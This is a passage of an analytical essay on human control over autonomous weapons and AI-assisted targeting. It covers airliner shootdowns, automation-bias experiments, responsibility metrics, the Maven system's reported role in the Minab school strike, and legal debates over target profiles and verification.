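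The example of the reflexive operator shows that a rule is too weak if an operator can satisfy it by pressing a button, but it doesn't show that judgement can replace control. An officer who correctly judges that a convoy is carrying refugees can't protect them without a way to stop the weapon. The comparison with the aircraft is also weaker than it looks. Pilots almost never want to hit the ground, so engineers can build that intention in years ahead. But whether a commander would still want to strike a truck that has just parked beside a bus depends on facts that nobody had when the mission began. The working paper itself mentions an attack on an authorised target that becomes unintended because the two sides have meanwhile agreed a ceasefire.

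Article 36 used almost the same example of a person pressing a button to argue that human control has to be "meaningful". Both sides therefore agree that reflexive approval is not enough, but they disagree about whether to require stricter control or give more discretion to the states that design the weapons.

The danger of reflexive approval depends on the target. DiNapoli describes the US Army's C-RAM, a gun that detects and shoots down incoming rockets, artillery shells and mortar rounds. A human certifies the target, but a former operator said that this amounts to pressing a button almost as fast as a person can react. Reflexive approval carries little risk here, because a falling mortar round is hardly ever a civilian object. It is much more dangerous when the target could be an airliner.

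### Air-defence crews that hit the wrong aircraft

Bode and Watts examine cases in which air-defence weapons mistakenly shot down three airliners and two military jets. Officials often blame such accidents on human error. That label can cover false information from the machine, people misreading correct information, or a weapon whose design and organisation left its crew without what they needed.

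On 3 July 1988, the US cruiser Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Strait of Hormuz, killing all 290 people on board. The airliner had taken off from an airport that military aircraft also used, while the Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats. The crew mistook the airliner for an F-14 fighter and treated its failure to answer radio warnings as a sign of hostile intent, though its pilot was probably not listening on those channels. The crew told the captain that the aircraft was descending, but the ship's Aegis combat system showed it climbing, and nobody senior checked. The ship fired four minutes after the airliner first appeared on radar.

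The crew misread correct data, but the system's design made this easier. Aegis had automatically given the airliner a new track number, and its old number now belonged to a US Navy plane landing on an aircraft carrier. The captain didn't know about the change, and anyone who looked up the old number would have found a descending aircraft.

Accounts differ on whether Aegis identified the aircraft. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) write in *What is Human in Judgment?* that it correctly identified an airliner and that the crew rejected the identification. The Pentagon investigation that Bode and Watts cite is the better authority. According to it, Aegis could not determine types of aircraft, so the crew had to identify the aircraft themselves and got it wrong.

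A correct identification was possible. A nearby frigate, USS Sides, had the same radar data, and its captain held fire because the aircraft wasn't behaving like a fighter. But captains in the Gulf also knew that waiting could be deadly. In May 1987, the frigate USS Stark had tracked an Iraqi jet for an hour without engaging it, and the jet's missiles killed 37 sailors. The United States then gave its captains more freedom to shoot first. The captain of the Vincennes had full authority to refuse, but the attack on the Stark and the looser rules that followed both encouraged him to fire.

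The missile crew that shot down Malaysia Airlines Flight 17 probably lacked the information to identify it. Their Buk missile destroyed the airliner over eastern Ukraine on 17 July 2014, killing 298 people. A Buk battery normally includes a command vehicle and a large separate radar, but this launcher was operating alone in territory controlled by pro-Russian separatists. Its crew probably had no access to civil air traffic data and could see little more than a target's height and movement. Some experts think the crew mistook the airliner for a Ukrainian military transport. If so, the crew made the error, but whoever sent the launcher out alone had removed the main means of avoiding it. When Bode and Watts wrote, it was uncertain how much of the engagement was automatic, so the case is not evidence of machine error.

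An Iranian Tor-M1 fired two missiles at Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752 just after it left Tehran on 8 January 2020, killing 176 people. Hours earlier, Iran had attacked bases housing American troops, and its air defences had received warnings of incoming cruise missiles. An Iranian commander said that the operator mistook the airliner for a cruise missile. The operator had about ten seconds to interpret the radar data and tried to get permission to fire, but the message did not get through.

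The airliner's speed, height and position in a civilian flight corridor should have made clear what it was. Iran's account suggests that the weapon was in manual mode, because an airliner flies so differently from a cruise missile that the software would not have confused them. That points to human error, under conditions that made error likely. The failed request for permission is just as important. If approval is truly required, the crew cannot attack when the communications link fails. Here the crew was supposed to ask but could fire without an answer, so approval from above was a procedure that did not physically restrain the weapon.

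The two Patriot cases are the only ones in which the machine clearly made the first mistake. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, American Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F-18, killing three crew members. The software classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar. A friendly jet could meet the criteria for this classification because they were based on the many anti-radiation missiles found worldwide rather than on the threat expected from Iraq. In a separate check, the battery sent a signal that friendly aircraft should answer, but the Tornado did not respond.

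The crew had about a minute to notice that something was wrong, and little information to help them. The US Army had trained its crews to react quickly and trust the system. It was so confident in the Patriot's automatic mode, in which operators have little more than a veto, that it had cut their training. It had also not told them about known problems with classification. The officer who decided to fire on the Tornado was a 22-year-old lieutenant who had just finished training. Two of the Patriot's eleven engagements in the campaign hit friendly aircraft.

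Afterwards the United States required Patriot crews to get specific authorisation from the Air Force before firing. According to John Hawley, an army psychologist who had worked on the Patriot for years, this effectively put the weapon out of use, because ballistic missiles arrive too fast for crews to get authorisation first. The requirement protected friendly aircraft but left the people the Patriot was there to defend more exposed to attack.

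Bode and Watts conclude that automation has made human control meaningless in some situations. Their cases support this for the crews involved, but can't be used to estimate how common the problem is, because a study of accidents leaves out the times an operator stopped a bad strike. The cases are better evidence of how operators fail. Every crew lacked time, information or an understanding of the system, and most lacked more than one.

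Operators still tend to get the blame. DiNapoli uses researcher Madeleine Elish's term "moral crumple zone" for a person who absorbs the blame for a system's failure. DiNapoli's example is the destroyer USS John S. McCain, which hit an oil tanker near Singapore in 2017. Ten sailors died. The Navy's first investigation blamed the crew, and the Navy charged the captain with homicide. Civilian investigators found that the design of the touch-screen steering system had made the crew's mistakes more likely, but nobody responsible for developing it faced any known consequences. Operators who approve strikes under similar conditions would be the scapegoats Enemark warned about.

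### Automatic and deliberate reasoning

In *Guidelines for the human control of weapons systems* (2018), Noel Sharkey, a professor of AI and robotics who chaired the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, uses psychology to explain why operators accept a machine's output. He starts from the familiar distinction between automatic and deliberate reasoning. Automatic reasoning is fast and effortless, and handles routine tasks such as riding a bicycle. Deliberate reasoning is slow and takes attention and memory, so stress or a deadline easily disrupts it. Automatic reasoning comes first, and people can override it only if they have attention to spare.

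Four features of automatic reasoning make it unsuitable for checking targets. Operators who reason automatically settle on one interpretation and suppress doubt. They invent causes and intentions from fragments of information, so people loading rakes onto a truck seem to be loading rifles. They tend to believe what they hear, including a computer's suggestion. They also ignore missing evidence, so a man firing a rifle looks like a fighter if they haven't checked whether he is shooting at a wolf attacking his goats.

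Sharkey grades control on this basis, and the best arrangement is for a person to deliberate about a target before starting any attack. Choosing from a list drawn up by software could be acceptable if the person has time to deliberate, though ranking the list encourages people to take the top entry. Sharkey rejects having software select one target for a human to approve, and also rejects giving the human only a limited time to veto. The evidence against approval includes an experiment by Mary Cummings on software for redirecting Tomahawk missiles in flight. When the computer's recommendation was wrong, operators who only had to approve it were significantly less accurate.

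The argument against a short veto is strong, because the deadline takes away the conditions people need to reason deliberately, and the attack goes ahead unless they stop it. The argument against approval is weaker. People who approve a single recommendation are prone to a certain mistake, but how often they make it, and whether training and better information can help, are still empirical questions.

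### Experiments on automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without adequate checking. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) tested 9,000 adults from nine countries for it, including the United States, Russia and China. Participants used the shapes of an aircraft's wings and tail to decide whether it belonged to their own country's military or an adversary's. After five practice rounds, they did ten more with a time limit of seven or ten seconds. In most rounds they gave an answer, received advice described as coming from either an AI or a human analyst, and could then change their answer. The advice was right or wrong at random.

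People who knew least about AI were slightly inclined to reject its advice. Those who knew a little relied on it too much, and this over-reliance levelled off among those who knew most. If this holds for soldiers, a short introductory course could leave operators worse at supervising a machine than no course would.

Kahn and colleagues repeated the experiment in May 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared the cadets with 702 civilians from the earlier study who were also aged about 18 to 25 and had been to university. In the easier rounds, where participants could check the picture against a guide, the cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9% of all trials, including those in which the advice was right, and the civilians did so in 9%. Kahn and colleagues estimated that, in trials where the advice was wrong, cadets followed it 8.3% of the time and civilians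 18.2%, after adjusting for differences such as age and skill at the task.

The cadets also considered the adviser's reliability. They changed their answers in 8.5% of cases when the researchers described the adviser as extensively tested, but in only 4.6% when they described it as still undergoing tests. The civilians hardly distinguished between the two (11.7% and 11.4%). A real approval requires this kind of understanding, but it did not make the cadets any better at using good advice. Both groups failed to switch to a correct AI answer in about 45% of trials, though the experiment can't separate distrust of the AI from confidence in one's own first answer.

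These results are encouraging for anyone who wants to rely on trained operators, but the cadets were tested at a screen, with no danger and no superior waiting for an answer. The cadets also differ from civilians in many ways, so the comparison cannot show that military training caused the difference. The civilians had taken the survey three years earlier, when fewer people had used AI.

A harsher test produced much worse results. In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024) put 135 people through a simulated drone mission. In each of 12 rounds, participants saw eight images for about two-thirds of a second each, with symbols marking enemies or civilian allies. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and participants had to say which symbol it had carried. A humanlike robot agreed or disagreed at random, and they could change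 their answer before deciding whether to fire a missile. The researchers had reminded them that mistakes could kill children, and the robot had told them that it could be wrong and that the decision was theirs.

When the robot disagreed, participants reversed their identification in 58.3% of cases and their decision about whether to kill in 61.9%. Their accuracy fell from 72.1% on their own to 53.8% after the robot disagreed, little better than chance.

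Calling all of this overtrust is a little unfair to the participants. They were unsure of their own answers, rating their initial confidence at about 55 out of 100 on average, and nobody told them that the robot's advice was random or how well they were doing. Deferring to a robot that seems competent is reasonable in that position. But operators in war are often in the same position, since they may not learn until much later, if ever, whom a strike killed.

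The two experiments fit the idea that independent information matters more than time. Holbrook and colleagues let people study the final image for as long as they liked, but it gave them nothing to check the robot's advice against. The cadets and civilians in the other experiment had only seconds, but they could compare the aircraft with a guide, and they followed wrong advice far less often. The tasks, advisers and participants all differed, so this explanation is plausible but unproven.

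Both experiments were easier than real targeting in one respect, because participants committed to an answer before they heard the advice, whereas an operator whose software proposes targets sees the machine's answer first. Participants also faced no penalty for refusing, so we can infer little from the results about operators who expect trouble if they refuse. Kahn and colleagues cite a review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, which found that people make more errors of this kind with automation that is consistently very accurate than with automation whose accuracy varies. An operator who has seen a system be right 500 times has little reason to check the next recommendation carefully.

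### Measuring the operator's influence

If approval can be empty, it would help to measure how much an operator contributes. Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, propose a way to do this. They use entropy, a measure of uncertainty. A fair coin toss has an entropy of one bit, and an outcome that is certain has none. Their measure of human responsibility is the share of uncertainty about the outcome that remains once the machine's part is known:

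Resp(Z) = H(Z | Y₁, …, Yₘ, Yₐ, Yₛ) / H(Z)

Here Z is the action the whole system carries out, and H(Z) is its entropy. The Y terms are the data the machine acquired (Y₁ to Yₘ), its analysis (Yₐ) and the action it selected (Yₛ). The numerator is the uncertainty about Z that remains when all the Y terms are known. For a weapon that classifies each object as a target or not and leaves the decision to a person, the formula reduces to H(Z | Y) / H(Z), where Y is the machine's classification. The result ranges from 0, when Y fully determines Z, to 1, when Y gives no information about Z.

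Suppose the machine recommends striking half of the objects it detects, and the operator departs from its advice 5% of the time, equally often in each direction. Half of all objects still end up as targets, so H(Z) is one bit. Once the machine's advice is known, the remaining uncertainty is that of a 5% chance:

−0.05 log₂ 0.05 − 0.95 log₂ 0.95 ≈ 0.29

The operator's responsibility is therefore about 0.29. If the operator departs from the advice 30% of the time, it rises to about 0.88. The scale isn't proportional, because even occasional departures make the outcome noticeably harder to predict.

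An operator who ignores the machine and tosses a coin gets the highest possible score, 1, so the measure tracks the operator's influence and not the quality of their decisions. It is also an odd measure of influence, because an operator who always did the opposite of what the machine advised would change every outcome but score 0. Anyone who knew the machine's advice could still predict what that operator would do.

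Douer and Meyer also calculated how much an ideally rational operator would contribute. This depends mainly on how well the person and the machine can each tell targets from other objects. If the machine's ability is more than twice the person's, the person's responsibility falls below 20%, and at more than three times it is close to zero. These figures assume that the operator and the machine's designers agree on how bad each kind of mistake is. An operator who considers false strikes much worse than the designers did will rely less on even a superior machine. With a machine three times as capable as the person, responsibility rose from under 10% to between 40% and 50% when Douer and Meyer made the two differ by more than a factor of ten in how readily they classify something as a target.

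A low score is therefore not always a fault, because someone who knows that a machine is much better at the task should usually follow it. The problem arises when a state keeps that person in place and presents the arrangement as human control. Douer and Meyer expect states to face a choice, as machines improve, between letting them act alone and limiting what they do. States that do neither may end up with operators who satisfy a rule and take the blame but have almost no effect on the outcome.

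The model also gives approval and veto the same score, because it leaves out time and assumes that the operator always makes a decision. Its other assumptions also favour the human. It treats the operator as rational, fully aware of how good the machine is, and in possession of information that is statistically independent of the machine's. *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (Douer and Meyer, 2019) examines whether such a model can also predict how people behave. The original measure is an average over many decisions, so it can't establish who was responsible for a particular strike. *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems* (Douer and Meyer, 2023) adds two measures for single past events. The original is most useful for comparing designs before anyone uses them, and a score near zero in trials is a good reason to question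 the operator's purpose.

### Maven and the school in Minab

The same problems arise when software only recommends targets and people choose and launch the weapons. The Maven Smart System, which the US military uses to find and process targets, combines data from many sources and picks out objects in images. Kahn and colleagues report that, before 2026, an American army corps using Maven needed only 20 people to match the performance of a targeting cell that had more than 2,000 in the 2003 Iraq war. In the war against Iran that began in February 2026, the US command for the region reportedly used Maven to get information to commanders in minutes instead of the hours or days it had once taken.

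Systems like this save much of their time by reducing human checks. In *Expediting the Targeting Process Responsibly using Artificial Intelligence*, a proposal from the US Army War College, Lowrance, Harris and Pfaff worry that AI might detect thousands of possible targets in a short time, leaving analysts with a long queue. They suggest a controller that compares the AI's confidence with the risk the commander will accept to determine which detections can skip an analyst's inspection. Only a human may give the final authorisation.

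The final approver is then the last safeguard for detections that no analyst has examined. Lowrance and colleagues treat that approval as making it safer to skip earlier checks. But the approver may assume that the earlier stages were sound, in which case each stage relies on the other to catch errors. The AI's confidence score is also a poor substitute for an independent check, because it comes from the same network that made the detection.

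The strike on a school in the Iranian town of Minab is a hard case for this kind of approval. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (Newsweek, November 2026) reported that Palantir's Maven software had helped the United States strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours, and that one strike in the war killed about 120 children at the school. Press reports citing American officials blamed outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. The Pentagon had not released its findings by late November. Palantir said there was no evidence its software was at fault, according to *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (Outlook India, September 2026).

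Maven is a decision-support system, so this was not an attack by an autonomous weapon. Nobody has publicly established whether Maven proposed the school as a target, what the person who approved the strike could see, how long that person had to decide, or what happened to the warnings. Maven reportedly ran the AI model Claude at the time. Dario Amodei, the head of Claude's developer, Anthropic, said in June that a human makes the final decision, but that he didn't know what part, if any, Claude had played in the strike (The Next Web, June 2026, *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used*).

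Without those facts, the strike doesn't prove automation bias. It would be an example if the approver ignored a clear warning because the software seemed certain, but not if the approver checked carefully against an old record that was wrong. If outdated intelligence was the cause, more time to review the target might not have helped unless the approver also had a recent image or a report from another source. Someone would have had to correct the record before the target reached the approver.

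## Control exercised before the attack

Operators who approve or stop strikes often have little information and only seconds to decide, while people who plan an attack usually have more time. Planners can send a drone to photograph a road, find out who lives beside it and read the weapon's test results. But if the weapon will find its own targets, they have to decide without knowing which object it will strike. They control the attack only through the limits they set and the conditions they choose.

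### Why the commander doesn't know the exact target

The difficulty comes from the weapon's use of a target profile. *Target profiles*, a 2019 discussion paper by Article 36, contrasts weapons that apply force to a "where and when" with weapons that apply it to a "what". An artillery crew picks the place and time of a strike, whereas a commander using a target profile picks a type of target, and the weapon strikes whenever and wherever its sensors find a match. Suppose a munition spends six hours searching a valley for vehicles with a certain heat pattern. The commander knows the valley, the duration and the pattern, but not whether a strike will come in the third minute or the fifth hour, in an empty field or beside a bus stop.

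A profile only approximates what the commander wants to hit. In one of Article 36's examples, an anti-personnel mine explodes under any weight above 10 kg, so a child or a goat can set it off as well as a soldier. An anti-vehicle mine that needs more than 150 kg reacts to fewer things, but a farmer's tractor will still set it off. States have already argued over such differences in landmine talks, because an anti-vehicle mine with a very sensitive fuse can behave like an anti-personnel mine. Narrower profiles reduce these mistakes but also make a weapon miss real targets whose readings differ slightly from the stored pattern.

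Commanders therefore need to know everything that matches the profile, including things nobody meant to attack. A weapon might detect engine heat, for example. If testers try it only on armoured vehicles, they may tell commanders that it attacks armoured vehicles, when it actually attacks anything with a hot engine. Machine learning makes such errors harder to find, because the objects that a trained system mistakes for tanks may not look like tanks to a person, and testers may never think to try them. A weapon that revises its profile after launch is worse, because it ends up using a profile the commander did not approve. The organisation Article 36 wants states to prohibit weapons that can do this.

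Some participants in the international talks have suggested also giving weapons profiles of things they must not strike, such as ambulances. Article 36 objects that the law presumes people and objects to be civilian unless there is evidence against it, whereas a weapon that spares only what it recognises as protected leaves civilians to prove their status. This is a good reason not to replace a narrow target profile with such a list. If the weapon uses the list only to check objects that already match the target profile, the list can prevent strikes but not add any, provided that commanders don't relax their other limits because of it.

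### Limits on the weapon, its surroundings and its supervision

*Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, a report from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) and the ICRC (Boulanin, Davison and colleagues, 2020), proposes three kinds of measure for dealing with this uncertainty, covering the weapon, the place where it operates and the way people interact with it. Under the report's standard for judging whether these measures are enough, the user must have reasonable certainty about the weapon's effects in that particular place and must exercise judgement and intent over the use of force.

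Planners can limit the types of target, the search area, the duration of the attack and the number of munitions sent. They can also mark schools and hospitals on the weapon's map as places it may not strike. Fail-safes can make the weapon stop, return or destroy itself if it malfunctions or leaves the area. These limits work best when a target's status is unlikely to change. An incoming missile remains a military target until it lands, but a house may be one only while enemy troops are using it, and a profile of the house won't show that they have left.

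Planners can also control the surroundings, either by choosing a place without civilians or by keeping civilians out. Navies declare exclusion zones and warn ships and aircraft by radio, and soldiers on land can put up barriers and signs. Warnings work only if civilians receive them and can act on them. The pilot of Iran Air Flight 655 probably never heard the radio calls from the Vincennes. Boulanin and colleagues note that signs and fences around minefields failed to protect civilians. Civilians who ignore a warning keep their legal protection, so the attacker still has to consider who may have stayed behind.

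The measures for interaction include a radio link, a screen that shows the target's surroundings and a way to cancel the attack. People need these to approve or veto an attack, but planners have to arrange them before launch and find enough people to use them. Boulanin and colleagues cite a formula by the researchers Robin Murphy and Jennifer Burke for the number of people needed, which is one for each vehicle, one for each payload and one safety officer. Ten drones with one payload each would need 21 people. An army that wants drones because it is short of soldiers is unlikely to provide that many.

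Boulanin and colleagues expect users to combine all three kinds of measure in most situations, and to tighten some when others are weak. If the enemy is likely to jam the radio link, planners should assume that nobody will be able to cancel the attack, and restrict the targets or shorten the search. Supervision might be unnecessary in a few narrow cases where the weapon attacks only objects and the other limits keep civilians safe.

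At the workshop behind the report, some experts thought that better machines would eventually need fewer limits, while others thought that the law requires human judgement however good the machine is. Both groups agreed that users should at least control the weapon's limits, its surroundings and its supervision. They did not settle how much certainty is "reasonable". A simple calculation shows what a commander would need to know to answer that.

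### How area and time affect the expected harm

Consider a munition that searches for enemy vehicles and sometimes mistakes a civilian vehicle for one. All the numbers in this illustration are invented. The expected number of wrongful strikes is:

Expected wrongful strikes = r × A × T × p

Here r is the number of civilian vehicles that appear per square kilometre per hour, A is the search area, T is the duration in hours, and p is the chance that the weapon falsely matches a civilian vehicle to its target profile.

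| | Wide search | Narrow search |
|---|---|---|
| Civilian vehicles per km² per hour (r) | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Area (A) | 50 km² | 10 km² |
| Duration (T) | 6 hours | 1 hour |
| Civilian vehicles the weapon meets, on average | 6 | 0.2 |
| Chance of a false match (p) | 5% | 5% |
| Expected wrongful strikes | 0.3 | 0.01 |

A commander who ordered a hundred wide searches should expect about 30 wrongful strikes, compared with one for a hundred narrow searches with the same weapon. The limits on the search alone account for the lower risk to civilians.

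This comparison overstates the benefit of the narrow search, however. If enemy vehicles are equally common everywhere and at all hours, the narrow search will find only a thirtieth as many of them. A commander who orders 30 narrow searches to make up the difference should again expect 0.3 wrongful strikes. The share of strikes that are wrongful depends on the mix of vehicles, whatever the size of the search. If 20 civilian vehicles appear for every enemy vehicle, a weapon that recognises every enemy vehicle and mistakes 5% of civilian ones for enemy vehicles will hit, on average, one civilian vehicle for each enemy vehicle. Tighter limits reduce the harm per enemy vehicle destroyed only if the commander uses them to pick places and times with fewer civilian vehicles per enemy vehicle, such as a stretch of road that civilians have stopped using.

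The formula also assumes that civilian vehicles keep appearing at the same rate. Suppose shelling in a nearby town sends families onto the roads, and the rate rises from 0.02 to 0.5 for two of the six hours. In the wide search, the weapon meets 54 civilian vehicles instead of six, and the expected number of wrongful strikes rises from 0.3 to 2.7. In the narrow search, the expected number would be 0.25 even if the families set out at the moment of launch. The commander could also check the roads again before ordering another search. The best argument for short missions is that the commander's information has less time to go out of date.

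The chance of a false match can change too. A 5% rate from tests with cars may be far too low for farm machinery, which Wood's anti-tank weapon might confuse with tanks. The formula also assumes that the weapon examines each vehicle once. If it circles over a parked car and examines it ten times, with an independent 5% chance of error each time, the chance of at least one false match is about 40%.

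The formula also assumes that the weapon stays inside its area and has enough munitions to strike every match. It counts a full bus as one vehicle and leaves out civilians near a lawful target. No commander will know all these numbers exactly, but a commander who cannot even estimate them has no basis for claiming reasonable certainty about the weapon's effects.

### Verifying a target that nobody has found yet

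Sari divides target verification into four tasks to show why attackers can't finish it before launch if the machine selects the targets. Someone or something must gather information about the target, assess how reliable the information is, determine whether the target is legally a military objective, and confirm that the object about to be hit is the one those findings apply to. Sari calls the last task individuation.

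A commander's decision in advance that rocket launchers are military objectives doesn't establish that the object a sensor has detected is a rocket launcher and not a lorry. The treaty rule on verification refers to "the objectives to be attacked", which Sari takes to mean particular people or objects, and courts have read the law in a similar way. In the case of the Bosnian Serb general Dragomir Milošević, the appeals judges looked at who the targets were in specific incidents and refused to accept that the zone in which an attack took place made it lawful.

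People decide in advance which radars the radar-hunting Harpy should treat as hostile military objectives, and this settles the legal question. They also set how closely a signal must match, and leave most of the rest to the munition. Sari considers the munition's role modest, because the signal it detects is the feature that defines the class of target.

The SPICE-250 is an Israeli guided bomb trained to recognise types of target by their appearance. Its crew normally assigns it a target, but Sari considers a version that would search an area for air-defence systems and artillery, select one and track it until impact. That version would rely on visual features usually associated with military vehicles, so its reliability would depend on how often civilian vehicles share them.

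Judging proportionality involves the same problem of timing. Nobody can weigh civilian harm against the value of destroying a launcher without knowing where the launcher is. Sari's *Target Selection by Machines* (2026), a post on the Lieber Institute's law-of-war blog at West Point, describes three ways to comply with the proportionality rule after launch. The weapon can send its sensor data to a person and wait for a decision, which slows the attack. It can make the assessment itself, which Sari considers beyond current systems. Or it can break off whenever an attack might harm civilians or their property, which would make it much less useful in most inhabited places.

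The ICRC rules out delegating legal assessments to a machine and wants users to be satisfied, when they activate a weapon, that every possible strike will be lawful. Boulanin and colleagues also treat the attack as starting at activation, because anything in the area that fits the target profile is in danger from then on. Sari replies that the ICRC's position would make every weapon that selects its own targets illegal, a conclusion the ICRC doesn't accept. No such weapon can comply if a person must classify each object, because nobody knows which object the weapon will select until after launch.

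Sari would let machines carry out parts of the duty. The treaty places the duty on those who plan or decide on an attack, but doesn't require them to perform every step themselves. They must still involve a person if this is feasible and would make verification more reliable, unless the military advantage lost through the delay would outweigh the added protection.

Sari is right that a commander can't identify an object that nobody has found, but the ICRC's position is easier to defend than Sari allows. If a commander has good evidence that only enemy warships can match the target profile in a certain stretch of sea for the next hour, every object the weapon could strike is a lawful target, and it matters little which one it finds. In a valley where tractors also match the profile, the commander has no such evidence, and a farmer's life depends on the machine's classification. Both views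 therefore support strict limits near civilians at present, but they differ over whether a reliable enough machine could justify loosening them.

Leaving classification to a machine also forces someone to turn a legal standard into a number. According to Sari, Norway's military manual requires a target to be more likely lawful than not, while France's requires reasonable certainty. Sari thinks the right level of certainty depends on the military advantage and on the harm a mistake would do. A soldier can weigh both without stating a figure, but a weapon with a fixed threshold attacks everything above it regardless of either.

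Test results alone can't show that a threshold is strict enough. In the example with 20 civilian vehicles for each enemy one, the weapon misclassifies only 5% of civilian vehicles, yet a match is as likely to be civilian as military, which would fail even Norway's standard.

### What designers and testers can control

Commanders can't measure a false-match rate during a campaign, so they depend on people who worked on the weapon years earlier. Boulanin and colleagues describe three stages of this work. When officials first study the need for a weapon, they specify what control its users will require. Engineers then build the adjustable limits, the fail-safes and the operator's screen. Before forces acquire the weapon, future users try it alongside the usual tests and legal review.

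Boulanin and colleagues want designers to work backwards from how people will use the weapon in a specific attack. If the plan relies on a supervisor, user trials must show that ordinary soldiers can do the job with the time and information they will have. Such trials could have revealed before 2003 that Patriot crews were in a poor position to question the system.

Tests can support a claim about error rates only for the conditions they cover. Results from clean cars at noon, for example, would not apply to muddy tractors at dusk. Even within the tested conditions, showing that an error rate is low takes many trials. If a weapon examines 60 randomly chosen civilian vehicles without a false match, testers can be about 95% confident that its false-match rate for such vehicles is below 5%. To show with the same confidence that the rate is below 0.1%, they would need about 3,000 vehicles without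 a false match.

Each state conducts its own legal reviews, and reviewers compare the weapon only with existing law. Article 36 points out that no explicit rule covers a weapon that develops its own target profiles, so a national review can't settle whether such a weapon should be acceptable. Even after excellent testing and review, the commander would still need to find out who is using the road that day, because only someone planning the attack can do so.

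### Tracking and tracing

In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018), the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed two conditions for judging whether this preparation amounts to human control. Under the tracking condition, the system must respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the relevant facts in its surroundings. Under the tracing condition, at least one person involved in designing or using the system must understand what it can do and recognise their own moral responsibility for its effects.

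Neither condition requires anyone to watch the attack. A munition could satisfy the tracking condition if it reliably held fire whenever its users had good reason to want that. A munition that attacks a vehicle flying a white flag fails the condition, even if the vehicle matches the target profile and the munition works as designed, because it can't respond to the crew's surrender as a reason to hold fire. Adding an operator who approves strikes by reflex would not help, because that operator wouldn't respond to the flag either.

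Tracing can fail because different people hold different parts of the necessary knowledge. Suppose an engineer knows that a weapon mistakes tractors for tanks, but not where the army will use it. The commander knows that it is harvest time, but not that the weapon makes this mistake. Even if both are competent, neither knows enough to judge the attack. A clear warning in the weapon's manual might fix this.

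Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven don't say how closely a weapon must follow human reasons, so their conditions can't replace error rates and limits. The conditions are more useful for finding a gap in an arrangement that looks complete on paper.

Kwik (2022), in *A Practicable Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control*, shows how one such gap can undermine the other elements of control. The framework has five elements: awareness, weaponeering (matching a weapon to a target), control of the context, predictability and accountability. Awareness of the weapon and its surroundings informs the choice of weapon and the control of the context. Awareness, together with control of the context, makes it possible to predict what will happen, and accountability builds on the other four elements. The commander who doesn't know about the tractors may choose the wrong weapon, set the wrong limits and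 expect the wrong result, and would be difficult to hold accountable afterwards. If Kwik is right about these connections, a state can't make up for an uninformed commander by adding more limits.

### Control through the chain of command

Many people already share control over ordinary attacks. *Lifting the Fog of Targeting* (Ekelhof, 2018) describes how NATO selects targets, drawing on military courses, exercises and conversations with more than fifty practitioners. Narrowing down the list of targets is only part of a six-phase process. Specialists also match each target with a weapon and estimate the harm to civilians. After the strikes, analysts assess the results, which inform the next round of planning.

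Ekelhof argues that people exercise control throughout the targeting process, so a debate about the moment of firing leaves out most of that control. Ekelhof cites a Center for Naval Analyses report on American drone strikes that supports this. It found that, despite the aircraft's advantages, drones put civilians at greater risk when forces overlooked problems elsewhere in the targeting process.

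NATO's targeting process is only a partial model for autonomous weapons, because many of its checks concern particular targets. Planners who approve a class of vehicles have no file on the individual vehicle that the weapon will hit, so they can check only the class, the area and the weapon. Analysing a whole network of enemy targets can also take months, and Ekelhof warns that forces could run out of prepared targets within days or weeks of a war starting. Ekelhof's analysis excludes self-defence because forces defending themselves don't go through an elaborate targeting process.

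Kate Devitt goes further in *Meaningful Human Command* (2023), arguing that people can exercise responsible command over an autonomous weapon in advance. Devitt's model is the advance care directive, in which patients record what treatment they want if they later become unable to decide. In an "advance control directive", commanders would settle what a weapon may do when events move too fast for people to follow, or so slowly that their attention would lapse. This is an attractive alternative to the kind of supervision the Patriot crews provided, because a commander who spends a day on a directive can consult a lawyer, question the test results and refuse the mission. Commanders already direct subordinates in a similar way, telling them what to achieve and avoid without approving every shot.

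The comparisons with patients and subordinates are imperfect, though. Patients accept risks to themselves, while commanders impose them on other people. Doctors and soldiers can also recognise when their instructions don't fit the situation, but a munition may go on applying its profile. Command in advance can therefore provide an informed person who answers for the attack, but it doesn't meet the modest requirement of dignity that someone can still refuse the attack at about the time it happens.

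### When everyone controls part of the attack

When many people share control over an attack, it may be that none of them judges it as a whole. For example, an engineer might assess the sensor, a lawyer the weapon and a planner the area, while the commander reads a summary. After a wrongful strike, each can truthfully say that they made only part of the decision. Boulanin and colleagues recognise that sharing control may weaken moral responsibility.

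Ekelhof sees the same danger, but points out that involving more people also gives them more chances to check one another's work. How much this helps depends on whether the checks are independent. If three reviewers each miss a fifth of bad targets and their mistakes are independent, fewer than one in a hundred bad targets will get past all three, but if they all rely on the same outdated record, they may all miss the same fifth. If outdated intelligence caused the strike on the school in Minab, more approvals based on the same file might not have prevented it.

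Another reply is that commanders have always relied on other people's work and answered for the result, which is fair if they can question that work. Ekelhof notes that a decision by one person or machine in the chain can limit what people further along can control. For example, software that labels a vehicle as hostile affects what the commander sees, and the commander may not know what it left out. Boulanin and colleagues therefore insist that earlier checks can't replace control at the point of use, where somebody has to judge the specific attack.

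The objection is decisive if the officer who launches the weapon merely adds the last signature. It is much weaker if that officer is free to refuse and knows what else matches the target profile, how much civilian traffic to expect and how soon that information will go out of date. Such an officer has not judged each strike, but has judged the attack as a whole well enough to answer for it. An officer can realistically know enough about an attack limited to ten square kilometres and one hour, but no officer could know enough about one covering a whole province for a week, however many people had checked parts of the plan.

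## How a weapon's characteristics decide which control works

Each characteristic of a weapon, and of how people use it, weakens some forms of human control and leaves others intact. An officer can study a ten-square-kilometre search area for a day before sending a munition into it, while a ship's crew may have 15 seconds to deal with an incoming missile. The same rule on human control would affect these two cases very differently.

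### Reaction time

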